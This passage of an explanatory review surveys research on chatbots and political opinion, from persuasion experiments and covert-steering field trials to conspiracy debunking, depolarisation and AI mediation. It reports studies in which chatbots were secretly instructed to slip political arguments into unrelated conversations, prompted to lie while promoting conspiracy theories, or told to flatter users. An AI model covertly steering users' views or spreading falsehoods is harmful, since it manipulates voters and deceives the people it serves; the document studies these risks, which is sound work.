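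The first three moved opinion by similar amounts, and the interview was often the weakest. This contradicted leading theories of persuasion, which predicted that the effects would increase from first to last. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. Argyle and colleagues concluded that a campaign could send one good message instead of holding a conversation.

These results conflict with the British study less than they seem to. The British team found that conversation added 40% to 50% to the effect of a message. If the message in the American experiments had an effect of 3 points, the same proportional gain would be 1.2 to 1.5 points. Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a gain of that size.

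The poor result for the motivational interview also fits the idea that information accounts for much of the persuasion, because the interviewing chatbot offered no arguments or facts of its own.

The choice of issues probably explains much of the remaining difference in overall effect, about 3 points in the American study against 9 in the British one. Americans have been arguing about immigration for decades, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues chose the first ten British positions because they knew public support for them was moderate, which left opinions room to move. The questions also differed. British participants rated the same statement that the chatbot had argued for. Argyle and colleagues averaged three questions, on border spending, the number of immigrants and visa rules, and an argument that changed someone's mind about visas might not change their view of border spending. Argyle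 and colleagues also used an older model, although the British results on model size and post-training suggest that this would explain only a few points.

So differences in study design explain most of the disagreement, and conversation probably persuades somewhat better than a single message. But in the British study, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5, which takes a minute to read, shifted views by 6.9 points, about two-thirds as much as the full conversation. A campaign would therefore change more minds with the message if voters were even twice as likely to read it as to complete a seven-turn conversation with a chatbot.

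## The view that ordinary use changes political opinions little

Several political scientists accept that a chatbot can persuade people in an argument but still expect chatbots to change public opinion little, because hardly anyone has such an argument unless a researcher arranges it. Joshua Kalla of Yale University co-wrote the two main papers behind this view. He also co-wrote the study that found chatbots more persuasive than campaign videos, so the disagreement is mostly about what happens outside the experiments.

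### Receiving a message and accepting it

The argument goes back to the political scientist John Zaller, who in 1992 divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Even a very persuasive message therefore changes public opinion little if few people receive it.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated both steps for a campaign that wants to win votes. They first ran two survey experiments on 10,417 people, using Claude models from 2024 and early 2025. The chatbots persuaded about as well as videos of people making the same case. In the first experiment, on college tuition for illegal immigrants, the chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later.

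The researchers then estimated the cost of a conversation with someone who isn't already taking a survey. They bought ads on Meta's social networks inviting people to talk with a chatbot. About $200 of advertising produced 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 points, a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one vote, for a total of $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost per vote to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, lowered it to $48. The researchers estimated that video advertising costs $100 per vote. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports nearly identical figures from the journal version, published in 2026.

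Chatbots look cheaper than video here only because Chen and colleagues assumed that a conversation persuades as well in ordinary life as in a survey, but that a video keeps just 1% of its survey effect. They had asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14%, which would cut the estimated cost of a vote won by video from $100 to about $7. They had reasons for choosing the low figure, since real campaigns often achieve very little and experts tend to overrate persuasion. But the estimate depends too much on this one assumption for a campaign to use it to decide which method to buy.

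The response to the advertisements is more informative. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. A 5-point effect on those 73 people averages 0.04 points across everyone who saw the offer. The researchers' figure for video was 0.05 points, even after they had cut its effect by 99%. Newer models, which outperformed campaign videos in the 2026 surveys by Chen and colleagues, would do somewhat better, but only with people who start talking to them.

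A company that owns a popular chatbot doesn't have this difficulty because it already has users. It could instruct the chatbot to slip political arguments into their conversations. Kalla's other paper tests this possibility.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads, voice and a phone version, so that people could use it in place of ChatGPT or Claude. In the summer of 2026 they emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used a chatbot brought a summary of their preferences from it. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to do tasks on the service, such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would get used to it. Average trust in the service rose slightly during this period. The researchers then randomly divided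 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks, starting on 5 August.

For the 1,422 people in the covert group, the system prompt instructed the chatbot to argue against whatever view of universal basic income the person already held. When a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to "weave in one or two sentences" about basic income, at most once per conversation. A control group of 1,106 and a third group of 632 used the same service without this instruction. In the final survey, a chatbot argued openly against the third group's views of basic income, while everyone else talked with a chatbot about autumn. All participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

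To give covert persuasion a good chance of working, the researchers chose basic income as the topic. Few Americans have a settled opinion on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it connects with many everyday subjects. The researchers also checked beforehand that both models could change opinions on it. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, an open conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the service's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, which users could select instead.

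After eight weeks, the chatbot's covert arguments had moved attitudes 0.034 SD towards its side, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 SD, so the effect is statistically significant only on the preregistered one-sided test. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, about ten times as far. On the question about a payment of $1,500 a month, scored as support or no support, the effect was 1 percentage point for covert argument (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 points for the open conversation. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and showed no clear sign that one was building up.

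### Why the covert effect was so small

Basic income came up much less often than the researchers had expected. Their final instruction had made the chatbot raise it in about a quarter of conversations in tests on real opening messages, but the rate in live use was about 3.4%. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested questions about money to the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

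Some mentions were too balanced to count as arguments, so only about half of the covert group met a real argument for the chatbot's assigned side. The estimated effect on those who did (the complier effect) was 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136, compared with 0.36 SD in the open conversation. The rarity of arguments therefore explains a factor of about two in the roughly tenfold gap between the groups, and something else must explain the remaining factor of about five.

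The covert conversations may have had little effect because they said so little about basic income. In a typical one, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open conversation. These sentences also appeared within an answer about something else, and the case against basic income often began by conceding its benefits. If persuasion depends largely on relevant information, as the British experiments suggest, such short passages were unlikely to persuade many people. More frequent exposure made no visible difference. The researchers used people's earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations each, against 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions changed no more. This is a weak test of heavy repetition, however, because the groups differed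 by only about one brief aside per person.

Forgetting probably contributed as well. Participants in the open conversation answered the questions moments after it ended, whereas some people in the covert group had encountered their last argument weeks earlier. Among participants who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because people's own behaviour determined whether they were in the subgroup, but it suggests that the timing of the survey explains part of the tenfold gap.

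Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller one, which showed that hiding a chatbot's instructions did not prevent it from changing opinions. For nine days in July, they paid 4,423 participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each participant a chatbot with hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. Participants with the slanted chatbot ended up 0.168 SD more favourable to social media than those with the balanced one. The difference was 0.101 SD three weeks later, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

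So a hidden slant can change opinions when the conversation is about the subject. In the main experiment, the attempt to insert a political argument into a conversation about something else failed. The view that ordinary use changes political opinions little therefore depends heavily on how often people bring up politics themselves.

### How often people raise politics with a chatbot

About half of American adults now use chatbots, but pollsters rarely ask about political use, according to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data that Anthropic released on conversations from April and May 2026. The best figures on political use come from records of conversations like these, and nearly all of them concern Claude, whose users may differ from those of more widely used chatbots.

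Anthropic has published three counts. *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) covers that year's presidential election, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers a week in late September, and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day, 3 November.

| Period | What counts | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before the November 2024 election (all Anthropic products) | Election-related activity | just over 1% |
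| April and May 2026 | Conversations mainly about politics or public records | 0.5% |
| 21–27 September 2026 | Conversations touching on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| 21–27 September 2026 | Conversations about elections or voting | 0.51% |
| 21–27 September 2026 | Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day 2026 | Conversations touching on politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
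| Election Day 2026 | Conversations about elections or voting | over 5% |

All the 2026 figures are for the United States. The spring figure is much lower than the September figure mainly because it counts only conversations whose main subject was politics. The smallest figure, 0.01%, is about 25 conversations in a sample of 250,000, and EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) notes that it is the upper end of Anthropic's 95% interval. Participants in the field experiment behaved much like Claude's users, with 0.74% of their conversations about the midterms.

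These numbers support the view, but even if few conversations are political, many people may have them. Someone who has ten conversations a week, the number Velez and colleagues paid for, has 80 in eight weeks. At the September rates, four or five of those would touch on politics, policy or social issues on average, and probably none would be about an election. People in the covert group encountered the topic of basic income about twice. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers on every political subject would have more opportunities to influence users than the experiment did, and in many cases the user would have asked about the subject. Free Systems makes a related point about Facebook. The company's executives used to say that political content was only about 6% of what users saw, but many people still worried about its influence on politics.

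Most political conversations with chatbots are requests for information, and only 3% in the spring data ended in advice or a recommendation. Normally, no one has told the chatbot to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) detected no effect on people's views when models discussed policy without being steered.

Velez and colleagues add that political questions probably come mostly from people who follow politics closely, whose opinions are especially hard to change. That is more plausible for people who want to argue about immigration than for those facing a ballot full of unfamiliar names. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding when the contest was a judicial race or a ballot measure. Earlier research on campaigns found larger effects on ballot measures than in general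 elections, so people seem to consult chatbots most on the choices where they are easiest to persuade. A reader's comment under the post by Free Systems makes much the same argument. Voters presumably ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer they sought may affect them more than one a researcher shows them.

### What happens when people see the aim

In the final survey, people in the covert group were 0.13 SD more inclined than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, 0.12 SD more inclined to call it biased, and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers asked these questions only once, so the answers cannot show whether suspicion grew over the eight weeks.

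Velez and colleagues conclude that a company attempting this would risk driving its users away. Their evidence is weak. The differences were little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People in the covert group trusted the service no less than everyone else and sent about as many messages. But the researchers were paying them to keep using it, so the experiment could not have shown many people leaving.

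People can also recognize that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still change their minds. Participants rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.55 SD higher than the control chat for trying to persuade them, and it changed their views ten times as much as the covert one. Two sets of experiments estimate how much this awareness weakens persuasion.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested accusations of bias like those politicians now make about chatbots. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control brings the benefits its supporters expect or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed the belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. Before the discussion, some read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the opposing party.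 The strongest version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without any message, and by 0.86 after the strongest message, a 28% reduction in persuasion (interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who abandoned the belief altogether dropped from 34% to 22%. People who saw the message wrote more and argued back more, rather than ignoring a source they thought biased, as DiGiuseppe and Robison had thought they might. The message made people equally resistant to accurate information, which is a drawback if chatbots have anything useful to teach.

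Orchinik and Rand tested a more neutral warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They warned people that language models can sound confident while presenting only one side, and that someone can prompt a model to persuade. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly lower general trust in AI, whereas the accusation of party bias had lowered it slightly.

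The warning may have removed less than "about half" of the effect. It reduced the change by 2.1 points, from an average of 8.4 without a warning, which is closer to a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 figure is very uncertain, so the safest reading is that the warning reduced the effect substantially but left much of it in place.

Both experiments showed people the message directly before the conversation. A company that was secretly steering its users would not warn them like this, and the effect of a warning read once in a newspaper may have faded by the time the reader uses a chatbot. Accusations of bias are more likely to reach people in practice, because politicians have their own reasons for repeating them. President Trump has often called AI "woke", and DiGiuseppe and Robison found that Republicans who had read no message were already more likely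 than Democrats to think ChatGPT biased against their party. If chatbots become a partisan issue, survey experiments conducted before then will overstate chatbots' influence.

### How far the field experiment carries

The main evidence for this view is one experiment on one policy, basic income. The choice of policy mostly strengthens the conclusion. People already know a great deal about presidential candidates, so if eight weeks of covert argument barely changed opinions on basic income, it would probably change opinions of a candidate even less.

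The instruction is a better reason for doubt. It limited the chatbot to a sentence or two of argument, and a second model deleted closing paragraphs that raised basic income in a forced way. An operator who cared less about discovery could argue at greater length. Users might like those answers less. The researchers generated replies to 437 opening messages from covert conversations under the open-persuasion instruction, and a model trained to predict people's preferences scored the covert reply higher in 67% of cases. The operator would also risk being caught. Remarks about South Africa by xAI's Grok became news within days, and Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect a change of this kind by repeatedly putting the same questions to a chatbot. But someone has to run those checks, and a slant that appears only when someone asks about a particular ballot measure would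 be harder to find than one that appears in answers to questions about baseball.

The researchers also changed only the system prompt, whereas a company could train its model to persuade. In the British experiments, the most effective method of that kind made a small model about 50% more persuasive. A similar gain would raise the covert effect from 0.034 SD to about 0.05, which is still small. More time might not add much either, since the effect of the social media conversations had largely gone within nine weeks. New mentions would have to shift opinions faster than the effect of earlier ones faded. The researchers had planned a further survey four weeks after the last one, but dropped it because the effect was so small.

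Small effects can still decide close elections, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a fifth of voters use one chatbot, and it moves them by the 1 percentage point estimated for the basic income payment. Support in the whole electorate rises by 0.2 points and the margin changes by 0.4, which would matter only in a very tight race. Now suppose that just 5% of voters ask a slanted chatbot about an obscure ballot measure, and it moves them by 21 points, as the open conversation did. Support rises by about 1 point and the margin changes by 2. Nobody has tested this second case, and it assumes a lot, but the chatbot wouldn't have to force a change of subject, because these voters asked about the measure themselves.

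Some voters already ask AI how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who was torn over the primary for mayor of Los Angeles and wanted to stop the Republican candidate. She asked Claude for strategic options, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a member of the city council. Such requests were very rare in September. The primaries in May had raised the share of political conversations by about 20% in the states that held them, and the share of conversations about elections or voting rose roughly tenfold between late September and Election Day. The field experiment's final survey closed on 1 October, a month before that peak.

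## The view that talking with AI can leave people better informed and less divided

Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar ballot measure usually wants to learn, and a good answer would leave her better informed. Several researchers argue that conversations like this could make people better informed and less divided. People who believe something false tend to have particular reasons for it, and few friends, teachers or journalists have the knowledge and patience to answer them. A chatbot can do this for millions of people at little cost. The evidence for this view is good on factual beliefs but thinner on hostility between political camps, where most of the improvement researchers found disappeared within weeks.

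### Correcting false beliefs

Conspiracy theories, which explain major events as the secret work of powerful people, are reputed to be hard to dispel with evidence. Influential theories attribute this to the psychological needs that such beliefs meet, which facts don't address. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, considered the simpler explanation that earlier corrections had been too weak and too general. Two people may believe the same theory because of different evidence, and a standard leaflet may not address either person's reasons.

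In earlier experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A language model condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then argued against the belief, responding to the person's own reasons, and the participant rated the statement again. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) puts the reductions in belief at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is unusually large for a correction. It also reports two new experiments with 2,193 American adults, which changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what produced such effects.

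| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
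| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only the instruction to avoid evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect, which fits the British finding that much of the persuasion comes from relevant information. The other comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect. The conversation works without a neutral-seeming AI, a friendly framing or long replies, but each of these might still add to the effect. The single message had about 79% of the effect of a conversation, so most of the benefit comes from a good answer to the person's reasons rather than from the back-and-forth.

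The standard conversation in the second experiment had an effect of 13 points, or 0.88 SD, compared with the control group. The SD was small because the researchers admitted only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, and this makes the effect look much larger than the effects on policy views. With an SD of 28, the effect would be 0.47 SD. The British chatbots moved people who initially disagreed with them by 15.2 points on policy questions. Conspiracy beliefs therefore seem to be about as easy to change as many ordinary political opinions, which is surprising given their reputation for being hard to change.

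Most participants kept their belief but held it less strongly. Among those who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23% ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The average rating after the conversation was 65.9, so participants still leaned towards believing the theory on average.

Belief also fell among people who might have been expected to resist. Combining the new data with the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues estimated a fall of 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust in AI and 7.3 points among people whose friends and family mostly shared the belief. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports a separate experiment with 955 participants, in which the AI still lowered belief when it was described this way. Costello and colleagues conclude that if the source matters so little, a well-informed person should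 be able to do the same. But nobody knows detailed answers to every argument about the moon landings, vaccines and the Kennedy assassination.

Chatbots may also be able to weaken belief in conspiracy theories without presenting counterevidence. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* tested a chatbot that prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and they held it with less conviction afterwards. That approach could be useful after a sudden event, when the evidence is still coming in, though direct argument has some effect even then. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, when some Democrats thought the shooting was faked and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn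 conversation reduced such beliefs by 0.38 SD relative to reading a fact sheet or chatting about something else.

### Planting false beliefs by the same method

All of these chatbots were told to argue for what the researchers believed was true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also tested the opposite instruction. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The researchers' prompts allowed the model to lie.

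The models could substantially raise belief in conspiracies as well as lower it, and they were not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the truth. Participants rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked it, and they came away with more trust in AI. This is a serious problem for any study that relies on people's own reports of having learned something, because the people who were misled felt better informed.

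Some results do favour the truth. Debunking produced more very large changes in belief than promoting conspiracies did, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. Debunking also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promoting the conspiracy had little effect on them. Instructing the models to give only accurate information made them far worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

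These safeguards work only if the operator chooses to use them. Someone who runs an openly available model can leave out the instruction to be accurate. The debunking results are therefore encouraging for chatbots whose operators care about accuracy, but they provide little evidence about other chatbots.

Even AI products that nobody designed to mislead can fail to correct false beliefs. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, examined the AI-generated summaries in Google's search results. For searches about "chemtrails", the supposed spraying of chemicals from aircraft, and "15-minute cities", a planning idea that some people regard as a plot, the summaries sometimes reinforced conspiratorial ideas already present in the search terms. Unlike a debunking chatbot, which is instructed to challenge the premise of a question, a general product may simply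 answer it.

### Learning about politics

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed 2,499 adults around the time of the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% said they had used one to look for information directly relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. Someone who asked a single question about a candidate would count towards that 13%, so the figure is compatible with elections making up a tiny share of the conversation logs.

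*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain. Participants rated their belief in claims about four political issues, including immigration, and then researched the subject with a chatbot or by searching the internet. Both groups came to believe more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones, and they improved by the same amount. The result held across issues, models and prompting methods.

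This is reassuring for anyone who feared that chatbots would misinform voters. It is weaker support for the claim that AI makes people better informed, because internet search did just as well. People who simply move their questions from a search engine to a chatbot should end up knowing about as much as before. The gain would have to come from questions that people ask a chatbot but would never have looked up. It seems plausible that people ask such questions, since asking is easier than reading several websites, but a trial in which researchers assign the questions cannot show how often this happens.

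### Moving people towards the middle

A better-informed public may still be divided, because people can agree on the facts but want different things. Some researchers have therefore instructed chatbots to reduce political division directly.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports the best-known of these trials. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated how much their government should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win). The trial excluded everyone who chose the midpoint, 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. Participants then talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. For half of them, the model had instructions and prepared arguments to move them towards the midpoint.

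Compared with the control group, these participants moved 0.39 steps closer to the middle. Walter describes this as a reduction in polarisation of about 20 percentage points, but he probably means about 20%, since people who began an average of two steps from the middle would have closed about a fifth of the distance. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative narrowed by 15%, from 1.86 steps to 1.58. Most participants did not change their answer. A month later, Walter surveyed 70% of the participants again, using a different account name and page design so that they would not connect the two studies. The difference was still statistically significant.

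Walter calls the control group's chatbot neutral, but it had instructions to make people "feel validated in their opinions" and to leave them more confident in the view they already held. If this hardened some people's opinions, part of the 0.39 comes from flattery in that group rather than moderation in the other. That part is probably small, because the gap between liberals and conservatives in the control group did not change.

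In August 2025, Walter tested three ways of changing people's minds about the statement that America should admit fewer immigrants each year. Participants talked with the chatbot, talked with another participant who would earn a $1 bonus for persuading them, or read a list of arguments. The same arguments were available in all three conditions. According to the paper's abstract, each method reduced polarisation by roughly 10 percentage points, but the fall in the human conversations was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The list reduced polarisation at least as much as the chatbot did.

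This second trial also had no untreated group. When a study leaves out everyone in the middle, some of the remaining people will give a more moderate answer the second time because people's answers vary from day to day. This probably explains some of the 10-point fall, but the trial can't show how much. The trial does show that a campaign for moderation might work as well with a leaflet as with a chatbot, provided that people read the leaflet.

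A more basic objection is that a chatbot that moves people to the midpoint is persuading them, just as one that moves them to one end is, and someone has chosen where to move them. In an earlier version of the paper, Walter acknowledges that the choice of the middle option is debatable and points out that conspiracy theories conflict with overwhelming scientific evidence, whereas opinions about aid to Ukraine are partly normative. There is no factually correct amount of aid for the chatbot to move people towards.

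Moderation can also lead people away from the truth. If one side of a dispute has the facts right, the midpoint is partly wrong, and a chatbot that brings everyone there will make the people on that side less accurate. In the Ukraine trial, the midpoint also depended on government policy. It was "current support", which in December 2024 meant the aid the outgoing administration was sending. If Washington had doubled or ended that aid, the same chatbot would have recommended a quite different policy as the moderate view. Walter suggests that public bodies such as the Library of Congress could offer depolarising chatbots, but citizens would have good reason to ask why a public library should steer them towards the middle of a survey scale.

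### Feelings about the other side

People can keep their opinions and still become less hostile to those who disagree. Political scientists call the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other "affective polarisation". Reducing it avoids the objection to Walter's trials because it doesn't require talking anyone out of a view.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, suspected that talking with a political opponent changes little when the opponent says what one expects. To test this, they had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each choose an issue they cared about, explain their position, and then exchange up to four rounds of messages with a chatbot presented as a supporter of one of the two parties. The chatbot was randomly assigned to agree or disagree with the participant's position.

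At the start, participants rated their own party 47.5 points warmer than the other on a 100-point scale. Among those who talked with a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them, the final gap was 5.3 points smaller than among those whose agreeing chatbot came from their own party. This was mostly because they became warmer towards the other party. They also saw the two parties as 9.6 points closer together on the issue. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them narrowed the gap in warmth by 3.1 points, but mostly by making participants cooler towards their own party, which isn't obviously an improvement. Participants' own positions on the issue did not change in any group.

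These figures all compare participants with people who had just heard a fellow partisan agree with them. Kim and colleagues chose that comparison because it resembles most real political talk. But without a group that talked about something else, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the surprising conversations from any harm done by the agreeable one. A chatbot playing a Republican who favours gun control is also not evidence of what Republicans think. People often exaggerate how extreme the other party is, so a smaller perceived distance may well be more accurate, but the experiment did not measure how far apart the parties actually are.

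After at least four weeks, the effects on warmth had disappeared. Kim and colleagues equate a two-point change with undoing about three years of rising hostility between American partisans, but this comparison makes an effect that lasted less than a month seem more significant than it was. Participants also found the surprising conversations less satisfying than those with an agreeable member of their own party, and trusted AI less afterward, so they would probably not choose such a chatbot.

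The format of the conversation matters too. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue about issues such as postal voting, either with a chatbot or in an essay. Some argued for their own view and others played devil's advocate. The chatbot held an adversarial debate with some participants and a cooperative discussion with others.

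People who defended their own view to the chatbot warmed more to their opponents than people who played devil's advocate, by 0.21 SD, although research on classroom debates suggests that playing devil's advocate opens people's minds. Zhu and colleagues think playing devil's advocate did less here because it meant listening to an articulate AI defend what the person already believed. For devil's advocates, the friendlier discussion worked better than the debate, by 0.26 SD, but the format made no detectable difference for people who defended their own view. Two weeks later, the people who had defended their own view were as cool towards opponents as they had been at the start. However, the second session dealt with a new issue, so they may have stayed warmer towards people who disagreed with them about the first one.

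Neither experiment gives much support to the common hope that people who dislike their opponents less will also be less willing to break democratic rules to defeat them. Kim and colleagues found no effect on support for violence or for undemocratic measures against the other party, but answers rarely went above 20 out of 100, which left little room for a decrease.

In the study by Zhu and colleagues, people who defended their own view to the chatbot lost 0.35 SD of support for democratic norms compared with people who wrote an essay. But those who played devil's advocate in both sessions ended with slightly more support than they had at the start. 44% of the first answers were already at the top of the scale, so losses were much easier to detect than gains. Only 58 people wrote essays, and the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. Neither finding deserves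 much weight until someone replicates it with more people and a better scale.

### AI as a go-between

In all the experiments described so far, the AI supplied the arguments. When AI acts as a mediator, the arguments come from people, and the AI helps them understand one another or find something they can all accept. In an early example from 2023, Argyle and colleagues paired people who disagreed about gun control and had a language model suggest more considerate wordings for one partner's messages. The conversations went better, and participants' views on guns did not shift systematically.

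The most developed mediator is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and built at Google DeepMind in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works and assesses what it might do for democracy. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the whole group might accept. A second model, trained on how people ranked earlier statements, uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system then combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the winning statement. The members write criticisms, the system produces a revised statement in the same way, and the members choose between the two. The process takes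 about 15 minutes per question.

In the 2024 experiments, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. The machine also took seconds, while the mediators took minutes. Groups were less divided after the process, and in a representative British sample, different groups moved in the same direction on some topics. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, so a chatbot that only summarises a discussion would probably do less well.

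The Habermas Machine avoids the main objection to Walter's chatbot, since no one decides in advance what position the group should reach. But it does not guarantee accuracy, because it selects statements that people are likely to endorse. If every member of a group shares a mistake, the statement is likely to repeat it. A statement can also be chosen because it is vague, although members have a chance to object during the round of criticism.

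Tessler and colleagues, who work for the company that built the machine, hope it could ease an old problem in democratic theory. The political scientist James Fishkin argued that a society struggles to combine equal influence, mass participation and careful deliberation. A national vote lacks the deliberation, for example, while a deliberative poll involves too few people to count as mass participation. Because the machine works in seconds, it could in principle serve very large groups, but the experiments used small ones, and Tessler and colleagues say much work remains.

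The system's first statements reflected majority and minority opinion in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority more weight than its numbers. Whether this is a defect depends on what one thinks a fair compromise is. The designers could change this weighting by choosing another rule for combining the rankings. The rules compared in an earlier version of the system ranged from counting everyone's satisfaction equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. Someone still has to choose the rule, but it is short and explicit, and participants could read and argue about it before they start, which users usually can't do with a chatbot's system prompt.

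## The view that relying on AI for moral and political reflection weakens it

A mediator does some of its users' thinking for them, even if everyone can read its rules. Some philosophers and AI researchers worry about this more than about any particular opinion a chatbot might spread. They fear that someone who asks a model whether a wealth tax is fair may get a sensible answer but become a little less able to judge the next question herself. They also worry about what happens to public opinion when millions of people ask the same few models such questions. Philosophers have debated parts of this case for years, but other parts are empirical, and very little data supports them.

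### Right answers without understanding

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Hardly anyone objects to relying on a map app, but relying on the moral app seems wrong to many people, including Howell, even if moral questions have true answers and the app gives them. Philosophers call such reliance moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, without understanding the reasons for it.

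On Hills's (2013) account in *Moral Testimony*, the app's user lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer. Someone who understands this can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can conclude from the suffering that eating meat is wrong, and if she starts from the conclusion, she can find the reason for it. She can also do this for a similar case that nobody has discussed with her, such as fishing. Someone who has only learned from a reliable source that eating meat is wrong may know that it is, yet have no idea what to think about fishing. The abilities come with practice, so an adviser can't simply pass them on.

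Hills also connects understanding with the moral worth of actions, which depends on doing the right thing for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told her to does the right thing, but what makes it right plays no part in her decision. The same is true of a voter who backs a ballot measure only because a chatbot recommended it. She may vote well, but she can't defend the measure to a neighbour or notice when an amendment defeats its purpose.

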